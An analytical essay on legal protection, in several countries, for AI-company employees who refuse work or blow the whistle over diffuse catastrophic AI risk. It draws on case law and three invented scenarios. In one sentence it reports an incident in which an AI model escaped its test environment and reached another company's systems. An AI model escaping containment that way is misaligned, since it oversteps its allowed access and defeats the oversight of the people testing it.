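# Legal protection for employees who refuse work over diffuse, non-local risks from AI

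## What the employee objects to and what the law assumes by default

Some employees of companies that build advanced AI systems object to parts of their work because they believe it could contribute to a catastrophe, even human extinction. The risk they fear is usually diffuse, meaning that it has no identified victim, place, date or route to harm. Employment law in the United States and elsewhere protects workers who remove themselves from certain dangers, protest together or report certain kinds of wrongdoing. Legislators wrote most of these rules for more immediate, concrete problems, such as unguarded machines or falsified accounts. Courts have hardly begun to decide whether any of the rules cover an engineer who refuses to help train a model because it might someday harm people she has never met. California law matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and several of their rivals have their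 headquarters there.

### What the employees fear

Employees have complained that the law overlooks this kind of danger since at least June 2024, when eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, and four of those six still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked the companies to protect speech, not for a right to refuse work. They wanted freedom to criticise, an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent body, and no reprisals against people who go public after other channels fail.

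By the autumn of 2026, the worry had spread well beyond the signatories of one letter. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it may hold back even at a cost, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An employee who agrees that internal models can be unsafe would find little reassurance in a decision not to release one, because she also objects to training it. The article is good evidence that the dispute exists, but it doesn't establish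 how common these views are because Mills gives no count of the employees who hold them.

Some staff have warned of the risk under their own names and even estimated its probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The outlet's editors called such warnings vague and impossible to validate, and added that nobody was describing an imminent threat. An employer's lawyer would raise the same two objections.

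Hubinger was responding to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just publicly resigned from Anthropic. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon did not think the company was cutting corners on safety. He feared that competition, between the labs and between the United States and China, would eventually push even a careful company into accepting more risk. This raises another problem for the law, because a would-be whistleblower with that concern has no wrongdoer to report.

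### At-will employment and the duty to obey

Most American employees work at will, which means that the employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. *CA Labor Code § 2922* (Justia, 2024) allows either party to end a job of no fixed term by giving notice to the other. *California 2024 LE Compendium* (Davis, DiNicola and Kirwin, 2024), a guide for employers' lawyers, explains that neither side needs a cause. In *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000), the Supreme Court of California accepted that an employer may act "peremptorily, arbitrarily, or inconsistently".

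An engineer who has lost her job over an objection has to find a specific rule that forbids the company to dismiss people for what she did. Showing that the objection was sensible, or even right, is not enough. Every American protection against dismissal that she might invoke is a specific exception to the default rule. Lawyers use the term "retaliation" for a dismissal that violates one of these protections, and for any lesser punishment for the same protected act.

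A second default is that employees must follow instructions. Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2856* (2025) requires an employee to comply substantially with the employer's directions about the job, unless doing so is impossible or unlawful, or would put "new and unreasonable burdens" on the employee. Someone who objects to training a stronger model will struggle to use any of these exceptions. She can do the work, and training a more capable model does not in itself break California law. She might well find it a burden to take part in something she thinks could kill millions, but the third exception requires the burden to be new as well as unreasonable, and the company hired her to train models. A court would probably also read "burdens" as covering those that fall on the employee herself, such as extra hours or duties, and not harm to the public.

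An engineer who did fit an exception would not breach her duty to obey by refusing the work. But section 2856 itself does not bar the company from dismissing her, and under section 2922 the company does not need a breach to do so.

In Britain, Germany and France, by contrast, an employer generally needs a fair reason to dismiss someone who has completed an initial period of employment. But refusing a lawful instruction is ordinarily such a reason, so an employee there also needs a rule that excuses her refusal.

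### Refusing, reporting and resigning

An employee who objects can do three quite different things, and people often run them together.

She can resign with almost no legal obstacle, since section 2922 lets her leave as freely as it lets the company dismiss her. But she gives up her salary, her influence over the work and sometimes much more. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2024 letter, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that the company backed down under press coverage and that the law had offered him little. Resignations also leave the company without the people most worried about its models. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, had this in mind when she announced the Coalition of Concerned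 AI Staff. In The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), she urges those who remain to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

She can make a disclosure, which means passing information about wrongdoing or danger to a manager, an authority or the public. This is the act that whistleblower statutes protect, and the protection depends heavily on what she discloses and to whom. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, quotes a congressman who took them for whistleblowers and a company spokesperson who said they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. Both descriptions could be accurate, but OpenAI has not identified the information or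 the recipient, so outsiders cannot tell whether a statute protected the researchers.

The employee can also stay in the job and refuse the assigned work. The duty to obey then applies in full, and she has the fewest protections. The terms employees bargain for are reasonable evidence of the protections they lack. Staff at Google DeepMind in London, who sought union recognition in May 2026, demanded an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds, among other things, as Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports. According to Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, the organisers now want that right in a collective agreement covering about 1,200 people. Their main concern is military use and surveillance rather than a general catastrophe, but a clause broad enough to cover those uses might well cover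 catastrophic risks too.

A statute that protects an employee's report of a danger does not automatically protect her refusal to work. If an engineer reports that a model is dangerous and then declines to work on it, the company can say that it dismissed her for the refusal alone.

The employees who need legal protection are those without the bargaining power to deter dismissal. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that the law is not the main protection for leading AI researchers, whom rival labs are desperate to hire, because they are nearly irreplaceable and firing dozens of them at once would be a public-relations disaster. That is plausible for a large group of senior researchers acting together, but much less so for a single engineer, and OpenAI's three dismissals suggest that a company will sometimes accept the bad press.

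### Five questions

The protections differ greatly in wording and origin, but most of the differences that matter for a diffuse risk concern five questions.

1. Who is in danger? Some rules cover only a threat to the employee or to others at her workplace, and some cover a threat to the public. In a global catastrophe the employee is among the potential victims, but only in the way that everybody else is.
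2. How soon? Several rules require imminent danger, meaning a danger close enough in time that an ordinary complaint or inspection would come too late.
3. Where does the danger arise? A hazard may come from the workplace itself, or it may be a danger at large, present throughout society as well as, or instead of, at work.
4. Does the conduct break a law? Some rules protect an employee only if she reports or refuses something illegal. Under others a serious enough danger will do.
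5. What must the employee believe? The common standard is reasonable belief: she actually holds the belief, and a reasonable person in her position could hold it, even if it proves wrong.

The fourth question has caused the most trouble so far. Gantt, a law student writing for the labour-law site OnLabor, notes that existing statutory and common-law protections generally cover only employees who report violations of law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body, since she could have described a serious danger without being able to point to a statute that anyone was violating.

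Lawyers who act for such employees therefore try to turn the danger into a breach of law. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued the company in a California court in June 2026, alleging that it fired him for raising concerns about the risks AI poses to humanity. The complaint, as quoted in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), also alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. xAI and its parent SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Many diffuse fears could qualify for protection if the court accepts a prediction of future illegality as enough, but few will if it requires a particular violation of a particular law.

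Specialists have disagreed about how far existing law protects these employees. In TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, an article from the week of the 2024 letter, the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn argued that a developer with a valid concern about a catastrophic impact should be covered by the public-policy exception. About 45 states recognise this exception, which lets an employee sue over a dismissal that violates a fundamental public policy. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor, saw little federal protection unless the employee could fit the concern into an existing statute, for example by showing that the company had lied to investors about the risks. The two views do not strictly conflict, because Kohn was discussing state law and Rapp federal law. But Kohn's is the optimistic one, and it depends on a court finding a policy against catastrophe somewhere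 in the law.

The fifth question is harder for the employee than it looks, because she must believe that the work is dangerous in the statutory sense or that it breaks the law. She need not prove that the catastrophe will happen, and when a senior safety researcher publicly puts the risk of extinction above 10%, an employer will have difficulty portraying a much lower estimate as eccentric. But a judge may find it reasonable to believe that there is a small chance of enormous harm without finding that this amounts to either of the required beliefs.

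### One engineer, three cases

Three invented cases help to keep these distinctions apart. They involve the same engineer, who works at will for an AI company in California.

In Case A, an employee's manager assigns her to help train a stronger model. She refuses because she thinks there is a 2% chance that the model will lead to mass death, though she cannot say how or when it would happen.

In Case B, the company's internal tests show that a finished model gives expert help with making a biological weapon. Release is a week away. Expert help of this kind is one of the few routes to catastrophe that California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, expressly names.

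In Case C, a robot run by the model has injured a colleague, and her manager tells her to work beside it.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in danger? | Anyone, herself included | The public, with no identified victim | She and her colleagues |
| How soon? | Unknown | Release in a week; an attack at some unknown later date, if ever | Now |
| Where does the danger arise? | Everywhere | Outside the workplace, through people who use the model | Beside the robot |
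| Does the conduct break a law? | Probably not | Possibly | Quite possibly, a workplace safety rule |
| What does her belief rest on? | Argument and her own estimate | Internal test results | An injury that has already happened |

The sections that follow return to these cases only where the result of a test teaches something.

Case B is less clear-cut than it first appears, because the release is scheduled but the harm would occur at some unknown time, and only if a stranger decided to build the weapon. Case C involves AI as much as the others do, but legally it resembles a forklift accident.

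The expected harm in case A is far greater than in case C. A 2% chance of a million deaths amounts to 20,000 expected deaths, while the expected harm in C is perhaps one more injured worker. Yet lawmakers had cases like C in mind when they gave workers a right to stop dangerous work.

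## The right to stop dangerous work

In most industrial countries, a worker may stop a task that is about to kill or injure her, and her employer may not punish her for it. This right generally doesn't protect an engineer who refuses work because she thinks it could kill millions of people, for two reasons. It usually covers danger to workers but not to the public, and it covers only imminent danger. British law has largely dropped the first restriction but kept the second, so it gives some idea of how much an American engineer would gain if Congress extended the right to cover danger to the public.

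### The American rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets employees complain about hazards and request an inspection by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act. Section 11(c) forbids employers to retaliate against employees for doing so. The Act has no express provision on refusing to work. The Labor Department's regulation on refusals, section 1977.12 of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), opens with the rule that employees have no general right "to walk off the job because of potential unsafe conditions at the workplace". Under the regulation, an employee who notices a hazard should normally tell her employer and, if the employer does not fix it, request an inspection.

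The regulation makes an exception for emergencies. OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act*, a 2019 guide for the officials who look into retaliation complaints, divides the exception into five conditions, and the employee must meet all of them:

1. She has a reasonable fear of death or serious injury. A sincere fear is not enough, because a reasonable person in her position would also have to conclude that the danger is real. Under the regulation, the danger must come from a hazardous condition at the workplace and must threaten the employee who refuses.
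2. She refuses in good faith. She is trying to avoid the danger, and is not using it as a pretext to get out of a night shift.
3. She has no reasonable alternative, such as doing the same job in a safer way.
4. She has too little time to get rid of the danger through the ordinary channels, which mainly means an inspection by OSHA or its state counterpart.
5. She has asked the employer to correct the condition, if she had the chance, and the employer has not done so.

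The engineer who must work beside the robot in Case C can probably meet all five. But however dangerous the robot is, the regulation may not protect her if she walks out without first asking her manager to switch it off, or if the job could easily have waited for an inspector.

California gives her a second claim that is easier in some ways. Section 6311 of the state's Labor Code protects an employee who refuses work that would violate a safety rule, if the violation would create a real and apparent hazard to her or her fellow employees. She has to identify a rule that the work would violate, but she doesn't have to show that an inspector would have come too late.

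In Case A, where she refuses to help train a stronger model, her claim fails at the start. The danger she fears is not a condition at her workplace, and refusing the assignment does not take her out of it, since a catastrophe would reach her at home just as easily. She also fails the condition about ordinary channels, because the regulation requires the shortage of time to result from "the urgency of the situation". Her obstacle is instead that OSHA inspectors have no power to stop a company from training a model, however much time they have.

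Case B, in which a model gives expert help with a biological weapon, involves a deadline and much better evidence. But the people in danger are strangers, and section 1977.12 does not protect an employee's refusal on behalf of strangers.

### Whirlpool v. Marshall

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), on facts that strongly favoured the employees. According to the opinion, as published by FindLaw, overhead conveyors carried components through Whirlpool's household appliance plant in Marion, Ohio. A wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught anything that fell, and maintenance workers climbed up to clear it, sometimes stepping onto the mesh. Several had fallen partly through, and one had fallen to the floor and survived. Whirlpool had begun to install heavier mesh when, on June 28, 1974, a maintenance worker fell to his death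 through a section it had not yet replaced. The company then forbade employees to step on the screen or its frame.

Two other maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, still thought the screen was unsafe. They complained to the maintenance superintendent on July 7. On July 9 they complained to the plant's safety director and asked him how to contact OSHA. He told them they "had better stop and think about what [they] were doing", but he gave them the number, and Deemer called the agency that day. On the night of July 10 their foreman ordered them onto a section of the old screen, apparently in breach of the company's new rule. They refused. The company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

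The trial court found that the men's fear was genuine and the danger real, but it held that the regulation went beyond the Act. The Supreme Court upheld the regulation, reasoning that Congress had passed the Act to prevent deaths at work and that nothing in it suggested employees facing death had to rely on procedures too slow to protect them.

The Court's reasoning makes the rule hard to extend to diffuse risks. Whirlpool argued that Congress had considered a right to refuse and rejected it. An early version of the bill contained a clause on toxic substances, known as "strike with pay". Once officials had found a substance harmful, the employer would have had 60 days to correct the problem. After that, an employee could have stayed away from the substance on full pay unless the employer had informed, trained and equipped her. The Court answered that Congress had objected mainly to the pay,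 and that the clause had not dealt with immediate threats of death or severe injury. So the regulation survived partly because it covers only fast-moving dangers. If OSHA tried to extend it to slow or uncertain ones, it would become more like the clause that Congress rejected.

Whirlpool also objected that the regulation let employees shut down a plant, a power that Congress had refused to give even to the Labor Department. The justices replied that the regulation only let employees keep themselves out of danger. It did not let them make the employer fix a hazard or make other people leave.

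An employee who refuses work to protect the public needs more than the right to keep out of danger herself. Deemer was safe as long as he stayed off the screen, whatever Whirlpool did next. But if the engineer in Case B refuses to prepare the release and a colleague takes over, the public is in as much danger as before. Her refusal protects the public only if it stops or delays the project, and the Court upheld the regulation on the understanding that it gave employees no power to do that.

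### Complaints about public safety

Federal law protects an employee who reports a danger more readily than one who refuses to work. Section 1977.9 of the same OSHA regulations, *Complaints under or related to the Act*, covers complaints to the employer and to federal, state and local agencies. But, much as with refusals, a complaint to an agency must concern the workplace, and one "touching only upon general public safety and health" is not covered.

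Because of the word "only", an employee who reports a leaking tank that threatens both a plant's staff and the town next door is still reporting a workplace condition. OSHA's guide for investigators also treats concerns about the employees of other companies as protected. It gives the example of a chemical manufacturer's toxicologist who objects that a label or safety sheet lacks required information about a hazardous chemical. By analogy, an engineer who warned that her company's model made warehouse robots dangerous to a customer's staff would have a decent argument for protection. A warning that the model could help a terrorist attack a city would probably not be protected, even though such an attack could also harm people at work.

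An employee whose refusal fails the test can still win if the company actually punished her for an earlier protected complaint. Either way, she has only 30 days after the retaliation to file with OSHA.

### Refusal rights in other countries

Other legal systems word the right to refuse more generously in places, but most still tie it to the worker's own safety. The main international standard is Convention 155, a 1981 treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. Article 13 protects workers from "undue consequences" if they leave a work situation that they have reasonable justification to believe presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. This protection is to be in line with national conditions and practice, which leaves governments considerable discretion. The United States has not ratified the convention.

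In the European Union, Article 8(4) of Directive 89/391, the 1989 framework law on safety at work, forbids putting workers at any disadvantage for leaving their workstation "in the event of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger" (quoted in *Oudahar v Esporta Group Ltd*, a 2011 judgment of the British Employment Appeal Tribunal). Read literally, this is narrower than the ILO standard, because it requires an actual danger and does not mention workers who reasonably but mistakenly believe they are in danger. National law can go further, as British law does.

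French law also protects workers more than American law does. Under the right of withdrawal (*droit de retrait*) in France's labour code, a worker who has reasonable grounds to think that her work situation puts her life or health in grave and imminent danger must alert her employer and may then withdraw. The employer may not punish her or deduct pay. The American regulation does not require an employer to pay for the hours an employee spends refusing, and the Supreme Court left open whether Whirlpool owed the two men for the six hours they lost.

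Since 2013, a separate provision of French law has covered danger to the public. A worker who believes in good faith that her establishment's products or manufacturing processes pose a serious risk to public health or the environment must alert her employer immediately, even if the risk is not imminent. The provision could help the engineer in Case B if a French court accepted that an AI model is a product in this sense, but it would entitle her only to raise the alarm, not to stop work.

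The Canada Labour Code does not require a danger to be imminent. Its definition of "danger" covers anything that one could reasonably expect to pose an "imminent or serious" threat to the life or health of whoever is exposed, before somebody can put the problem right. A serious threat can therefore count even if the injury would not happen soon. However, the Code's right to refuse work covers only danger to the employee or another employee, even though the definition refers to any person. The Code also applies only in federally regulated industries such as banking, airlines and telecommunications, so most AI companies in Canada fall under provincial law.

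| Rule | Whose danger counts | How close it must be |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2) | The employee who refuses | Too urgent for an inspection |
| ILO Convention 155, Article 13 | The worker who leaves | Imminent and serious |
| EU Directive 89/391, Article 8(4) | In effect, the worker who leaves | Serious, imminent and unavoidable |
| France, right of withdrawal | The worker who withdraws | Grave and imminent |
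| Canada Labour Code | The employee or another employee | Imminent or serious |
| United Kingdom, Employment Rights Act 1996, section 100(1)(e) | The employee or "other persons" | Serious and imminent |

### Danger to people outside the company

The British provision in the last row comes from Article 8(5) of the same European directive, which requires employers to ensure that workers can take appropriate steps against a serious and imminent danger to themselves or other persons when they cannot reach their immediate superior. Parliament dropped the condition that the superior be unreachable. Section 100(1)(e) makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee for taking, or proposing to take, "appropriate steps" to protect herself or "other persons" from a danger she reasonably believed to be serious and imminent.

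An employee can claim under section 100 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 without the length of service that an ordinary unfair dismissal claim requires. That is why the claimant in *Rodgers v Leeds Laser Cutting Limited* (2022), a Covid case in the Court of Appeal, relied on it. Google DeepMind's employees in London have the same protection.

In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef lost his job after he refused to cook chicken that he considered unfit for human consumption. According to Goldman and Lewis's article for personnel managers, *How safe is safe enough?* (2004), the case established that "other persons" includes members of the public. The American regulation would not have protected the chef, because the chicken threatened only the people who were going to eat it.

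The chef's customers were nearby and would have eaten the chicken soon after he cooked it. An engineer worried about biological weapons has to show that the law also covers harm far from her workplace. Her best authority is a remark in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *Von Goetz v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust*, where the judge saw no reason to confine section 100(1)(e) to harm at the employee's own place of work or to harm to employees. The Tribunal quoted the remark with approval in *Rodgers v Leeds Laser Cutting Ltd* (2022).

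In *Rodgers*, the Court of Appeal found it difficult to identify what had been at issue in *Von Goetz*, and held that the remark does not apply to section 100(1)(d), which covers leaving a dangerous workplace. But it did not question the remark's application to section 100(1)(e), so an employee in Britain can probably rely on that section when the danger is to strangers in another city.

An employee also doesn't have to persuade her employer that the danger exists. Khaled Oudahar, a chef at a London health club, refused three times to mop the floor behind the fryers because, he said, maintenance work had left electric wires hanging out of the wall. His employer asked the maintenance manager, believed his assurance that the area was safe, and dismissed Oudahar, partly for disobeying an instruction. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the employer's disagreement was irrelevant and sent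 the case back. It said the lower tribunal should have asked whether Oudahar reasonably believed in a serious and imminent danger and took appropriate steps, and then whether those steps were the main reason for his dismissal.

Under this precedent, an AI company could not defeat an employee's claim merely by showing that its safety team had reviewed the test results and honestly judged the model fit for release. The review would still matter as evidence, because section 100(2) requires a tribunal to consider the employee's knowledge and the advice available to her when deciding whether her steps were appropriate. If the team had carefully explained to her why the results were misleading and she had ignored the explanation, that would seriously weaken her claim.

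The two chefs' cases suggest that refusing a task can be an appropriate step. It is less clear whether staying away from work altogether can be. The judge who heard *Rodgers* in the Employment Appeal Tribunal doubted it, and both sides' lawyers agreed with him. Two years later, in *Abraham Goldstein v Marie-Pierre Herve* (2024), another judge in the same tribunal let stand a finding that a personal assistant took an appropriate step when she refused to come to her employer's home during a lockdown. That finding was made under section 44, the parallel rule against punishments short of dismissal. An engineer who stays at work and refuses a single assignment avoids this uncertainty.

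She has a harder time showing that her refusal protects anyone. A cook's refusal keeps customers from eating the chicken, but if one of forty engineers who can prepare a release declines, the release will probably happen on schedule. The statute doesn't require her step to succeed, and it covers steps that she only proposed to take, but a tribunal could reasonably doubt that a purely symbolic refusal is a step "to protect" the public. She would do better to refuse and also warn someone with the power to postpone the release. Under an earlier ruling, *Balfour Kilpatrick v Acheson*, section 100(1)(e) also protects an employee who communicates the danger to the employer by appropriate means.

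More drastic steps are riskier for the employee, because section 100(3) gives the employer a defence if she acted so negligently that a reasonable employer might have dismissed her for it. An engineer who shut down a monitoring system to delay a launch could well lose on that ground.

### Serious and imminent

Even in Britain, the engineer has to show that she reasonably believed the danger was serious, which mass death clearly is, and imminent.

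In Case A she puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%. A risk that low can still be a danger, because harm need not be certain or even likely. The wires behind the fryers would probably not have electrocuted Oudahar that morning, and a 2% chance of death on a single shift would be appalling in any industry. Her main difficulty is that she cannot say when or how the catastrophe would happen. Even if she were certain that advanced AI would eventually kill everybody, she would not necessarily believe that the danger was imminent.

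Case B is arguable, and the result depends on what has to be imminent. The statute applies "imminent" to the "circumstances of danger", and the engineer would argue that these begin on the day of release, when anyone can start asking the model for help. Similarly, a shop that starts selling faulty parachutes next Monday creates a danger that day, even if nobody jumps until the spring.

The company would reply that a faulty parachute can hurt someone without anyone intending harm, whereas the model hurts people only if a stranger decides to build a weapon, obtains the materials and succeeds. In the meantime, the company can add safeguards or withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable if the model runs on the company's own servers, but much weaker if the company is about to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it on their own computers. Nobody can take back published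 weights, so the release is the last point at which anyone can remove the danger.

The imminence requirement is meant for emergencies in which an ordinary complaint would come too late, and that purpose can also help or hurt the engineer's claim. With a week until release, she still has time to take the test results to senior managers or the board, which weakens her case for refusing. If she has already done so and they have decided to release anyway, her case is much stronger than when she first saw the results. No settled British authority deals with a danger of this kind, and a cautious lawyer would probably tell her that she has an arguable claim but should not risk her career on it.

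The case of Richard Gizbert, a London correspondent for the American broadcaster ABC News, gives some reason to expect tribunals to be strict. *Hazard or Hardship* (Hilgert, 2013), a history of the right to refuse unsafe work, recounts how he refused a third assignment to a war zone shortly before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. ABC fired him, even though its policy made such assignments voluntary. He won compensation for unfair dismissal, £98,781 at first and £60,000 after an appeal, but not because of the right to refuse dangerous work. The tribunal considered him to be in no danger, let alone imminent danger, because he worked in London and had chosen not to go.

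Under that logic, people are penalised for refusing early. It does not apply neatly to Case B, because the danger to the public doesn't depend on where the engineer is. But it suggests that a tribunal will look at the circumstances when she refused rather than at what would have happened if she had obeyed.

### The dispute over how wide the right should be

The labour scholar Jeffrey Hilgert argues that the international rules on refusing unsafe work fail the workers who rely on them. People often tell a worker who objects to a hazard to find another job. Hilgert thinks this advice is bad for society as well as the worker, because each resignation removes someone who might have changed how the workplace operates. He sees refusal as a right of citizenship, comparable to the right to press for change in one's own country instead of emigrating.

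Hilgert also observes that hazards to workers cannot always be clearly separated from hazards to everyone else. When the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, it killed eleven workers and caused an ecological disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. Executives later told Congress that any employee on the rig could have stopped work over safety. But ten hours before the explosion, workers had argued about safety with the company's representative, who simply told them how it was going to be, according to a mechanic who was there. Hilgert mentions reports that workers also tried to refuse unsafe work before the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India.

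On an oil rig or in a chemical plant, a right that covers only the workers' own safety may still protect the neighbours, because the same explosion threatens both. AI development mostly lacks this overlap. Training a dangerous model puts the engineer in no more danger than anybody else, so a refusal right based on self-preservation does nothing for the public. The gap Hilgert describes is therefore wider for her. However, his examples are much closer to Case B than to Case A, because in each one workers objected to a particular hazard that somebody could have fixed. The Deepwater Horizon also shows that a right to stop work does little good if supervisors can override the people who try to use it.

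Employers have long argued for keeping the right narrow. Whirlpool told the Supreme Court that employees might abuse a power to walk out in order to intimidate or harass the company. With diffuse risks, sincere employees are a bigger problem than dishonest ones. Whirlpool could repair its screen, after which Deemer and Cornwell would have had no reason to refuse. No repair would satisfy an engineer who thinks that every stronger model carries a 2% risk of mass death. Her refusal could continue indefinitely and would cover most of the work the company hired her to do. According to the Employment Appeal Tribunal, the employment judge who first heard *Rodgers* had a similar worry that any employee could "down tools" because Covid was circulating in society.

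A broad right would also protect people with opposite fears. One engineer might refuse to train a model because it could cause a catastrophe, while another might refuse to help delay it because a less careful rival would then build one first. A court would have to either protect both or decide which catastrophe was more likely, and judges are poorly placed to decide that.

These are strong reasons for leaving Case A outside the right to stop dangerous work. They are much weaker for Case B, where the company can end the dispute by postponing the release, adding safeguards or rerunning the tests, and where a judge can examine the test results. A legislature could protect the engineer in Case B using existing legal concepts. It could combine Britain's "other persons" with Canada's "imminent or serious", and keep the American requirement that she first ask the employer to fix the problem. The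 company could still give her work to somebody else and release the model on time, but it could not fire her for refusing.

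## Dangers that exist everywhere and not only at work

In the spring of 2020, Covid-19 was a serious and imminent danger almost everywhere people met. Some employees refused to go to work, and the disputes that followed were the courts' fullest test of refusals over a danger that also existed outside work. The employees in the best-known cases lost, mainly because their own workplaces seemed reasonably safe. But the English Court of Appeal also rejected the idea that a danger must be confined to the workplace before employees may leave over it. That ruling probably doesn't help an engineer who fears an AI catastrophe, because the law on leaving work protects people who can reduce their own danger by staying at home.

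### Rodgers v Leeds Laser Cutting

Darren Rodgers cut metal with lasers in Leeds. He worked in a well-ventilated space about half the size of a football pitch, usually with a handful of other people. When the first lockdown began on 23 March 2020, the government still allowed people to travel to jobs they could not do from home, and his employer stayed open. The company had hired an outside professional to assess the risk of infection. It told staff to keep their distance and wash their hands, and made masks available.

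Rodgers worked until the end of that week without objecting. On the Sunday he texted his manager that he would have to stay off work "until the lockdown has eased", because he had a seven-month-old baby and a young son whose sickle cell anaemia made Covid especially dangerous for him. The manager replied "ok mate, look after yourselves". Four weeks later the company dismissed Rodgers.

He relied mainly on section 100(1)(d) of the Employment Rights Act 1996, which protects an employee who leaves a dangerous workplace or refuses to return to it. He also invoked section 100(1)(e), on steps to protect oneself or others, but dropped that claim on appeal. Lord Justice Underhill, who gave the judgment, divided section 100(1)(d) into five questions:

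1. Did the employee believe that there was a serious and imminent danger at the workplace?
2. Was that belief reasonable?
3. Could the employee reasonably have averted the danger?
4. Did the employee leave, or refuse to return, because of the danger?
5. Was that the main reason for the dismissal?

The employee must win on every point, so the answer to the third question has to be no. But the danger need not be real, because Underhill thought a reasonable belief in it was enough. The judge in the Employment Appeal Tribunal had imagined workers who flee a leaking green gas that later turns out to be harmless, and Underhill agreed that it would be surprising if the law left them unprotected.

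Rodgers lost because the employment judge who first heard the case did not think he held the necessary belief. She accepted that he was genuinely worried about the virus, but he had not raised any meaningful concern about the premises or offered to come back if the company improved them. He admitted that keeping his distance there was generally "not hard". The day after his text, while he was supposed to be isolating, he drove a colleague with a broken leg to hospital. The judge concluded that he saw serious and imminent danger "all around", but not within the workplace. She added that a belief in such danger at work would not have been reasonable anyway, and that he could have averted any danger by following the official advice.

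Rodgers's lawyer could point to a formal declaration by the Health Secretary, made six weeks before Rodgers stopped work, that the virus was a "serious and imminent threat to public health", which is almost the wording of the statute. The employment judge held that the declaration did not settle the matter, and the Court of Appeal agreed. An engineer therefore could not count on winning merely because a minister had declared advanced AI an imminent threat to the public, as she would still have to show what she believed about her own workplace.

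The employment judge also worried that if the mere existence of the virus were enough, whatever precautions an employer took, any employee could refuse to work "in any circumstances simply by virtue of the pandemic". Lawyers call this a floodgates objection, meaning that a court should not accept one claim if the same reasoning would force it to accept an unmanageable number of others. Rodgers's written appeal challenged the judge's reasoning, but his lawyers did not pursue the point separately at the hearing, so the Court of Appeal never decided how much weight a tribunal may give to the objection.

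### What the Court of Appeal added

Rodgers's main argument on appeal was that the employment judge had read section 100(1)(d) as excluding dangers that also exist outside work. Underhill thought she had not done so and had simply made a finding about what Rodgers believed. The appeal failed for that reason.

But he added that she would have been wrong to read the law that way. The danger does not have to exist only at work, and it makes no difference that an employee might meet the same danger "on the bus or in the supermarket". These remarks do not strictly bind later courts because the appeal had already failed, but tribunals are very likely to follow them, since they come from a unanimous Court of Appeal in its first case on section 100 and Covid.

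Underhill also said that the employee must believe she is subject to the danger "as a result of being at the workplace". He was rejecting a suggestion by Rodgers's lawyer that the section also covers danger on the journey to work. Someone who feared infection only on a crowded train would have no claim under section 100(1)(d), even if she had no other way to get to work.

Together, the two remarks make the rule fairly generous. A cashier in a packed shop in April 2020 could have had a good claim if she reasonably believed that standing at the till exposed her to a serious and imminent danger, even if every other shop in town was just as dangerous. The Court of Appeal's supermarket example suggests that a workplace does not have to be more dangerous than the rest of society. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's judgment could be read as requiring this, because it described Rodgers as thinking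 that his workplace posed "no greater a risk than there was at large".

### NFIB v. OSHA and universal risk

The US Supreme Court was less willing to treat Covid as a workplace danger in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022), usually known as *NFIB v. OSHA*, although the case was not about refusing work. It concerned an emergency OSHA rule that told employers with at least 100 employees to require either vaccination or weekly tests and masks. The rule covered about 84 million workers. By six votes to three, the Court suspended it while the litigation continued, because the majority thought the challengers would probably succeed in showing that OSHA had exceeded its powers.

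The majority called Covid a "universal risk", comparable to crime or air pollution, because people catch it at home, at school and at sporting events. It said that Covid is not an occupational hazard in most jobs, and that OSHA could not regulate the hazards of daily life just because most Americans have jobs and face them at work too. It also said the agency had never before adopted a broad public health rule against a threat "untethered, in any causal sense, from the workplace".

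The majority said OSHA could still regulate where the virus posed a special danger because of the features of a particular job or workplace. It had no doubt that this covered researchers who work with the virus, and it also included people working in especially crowded or cramped conditions.

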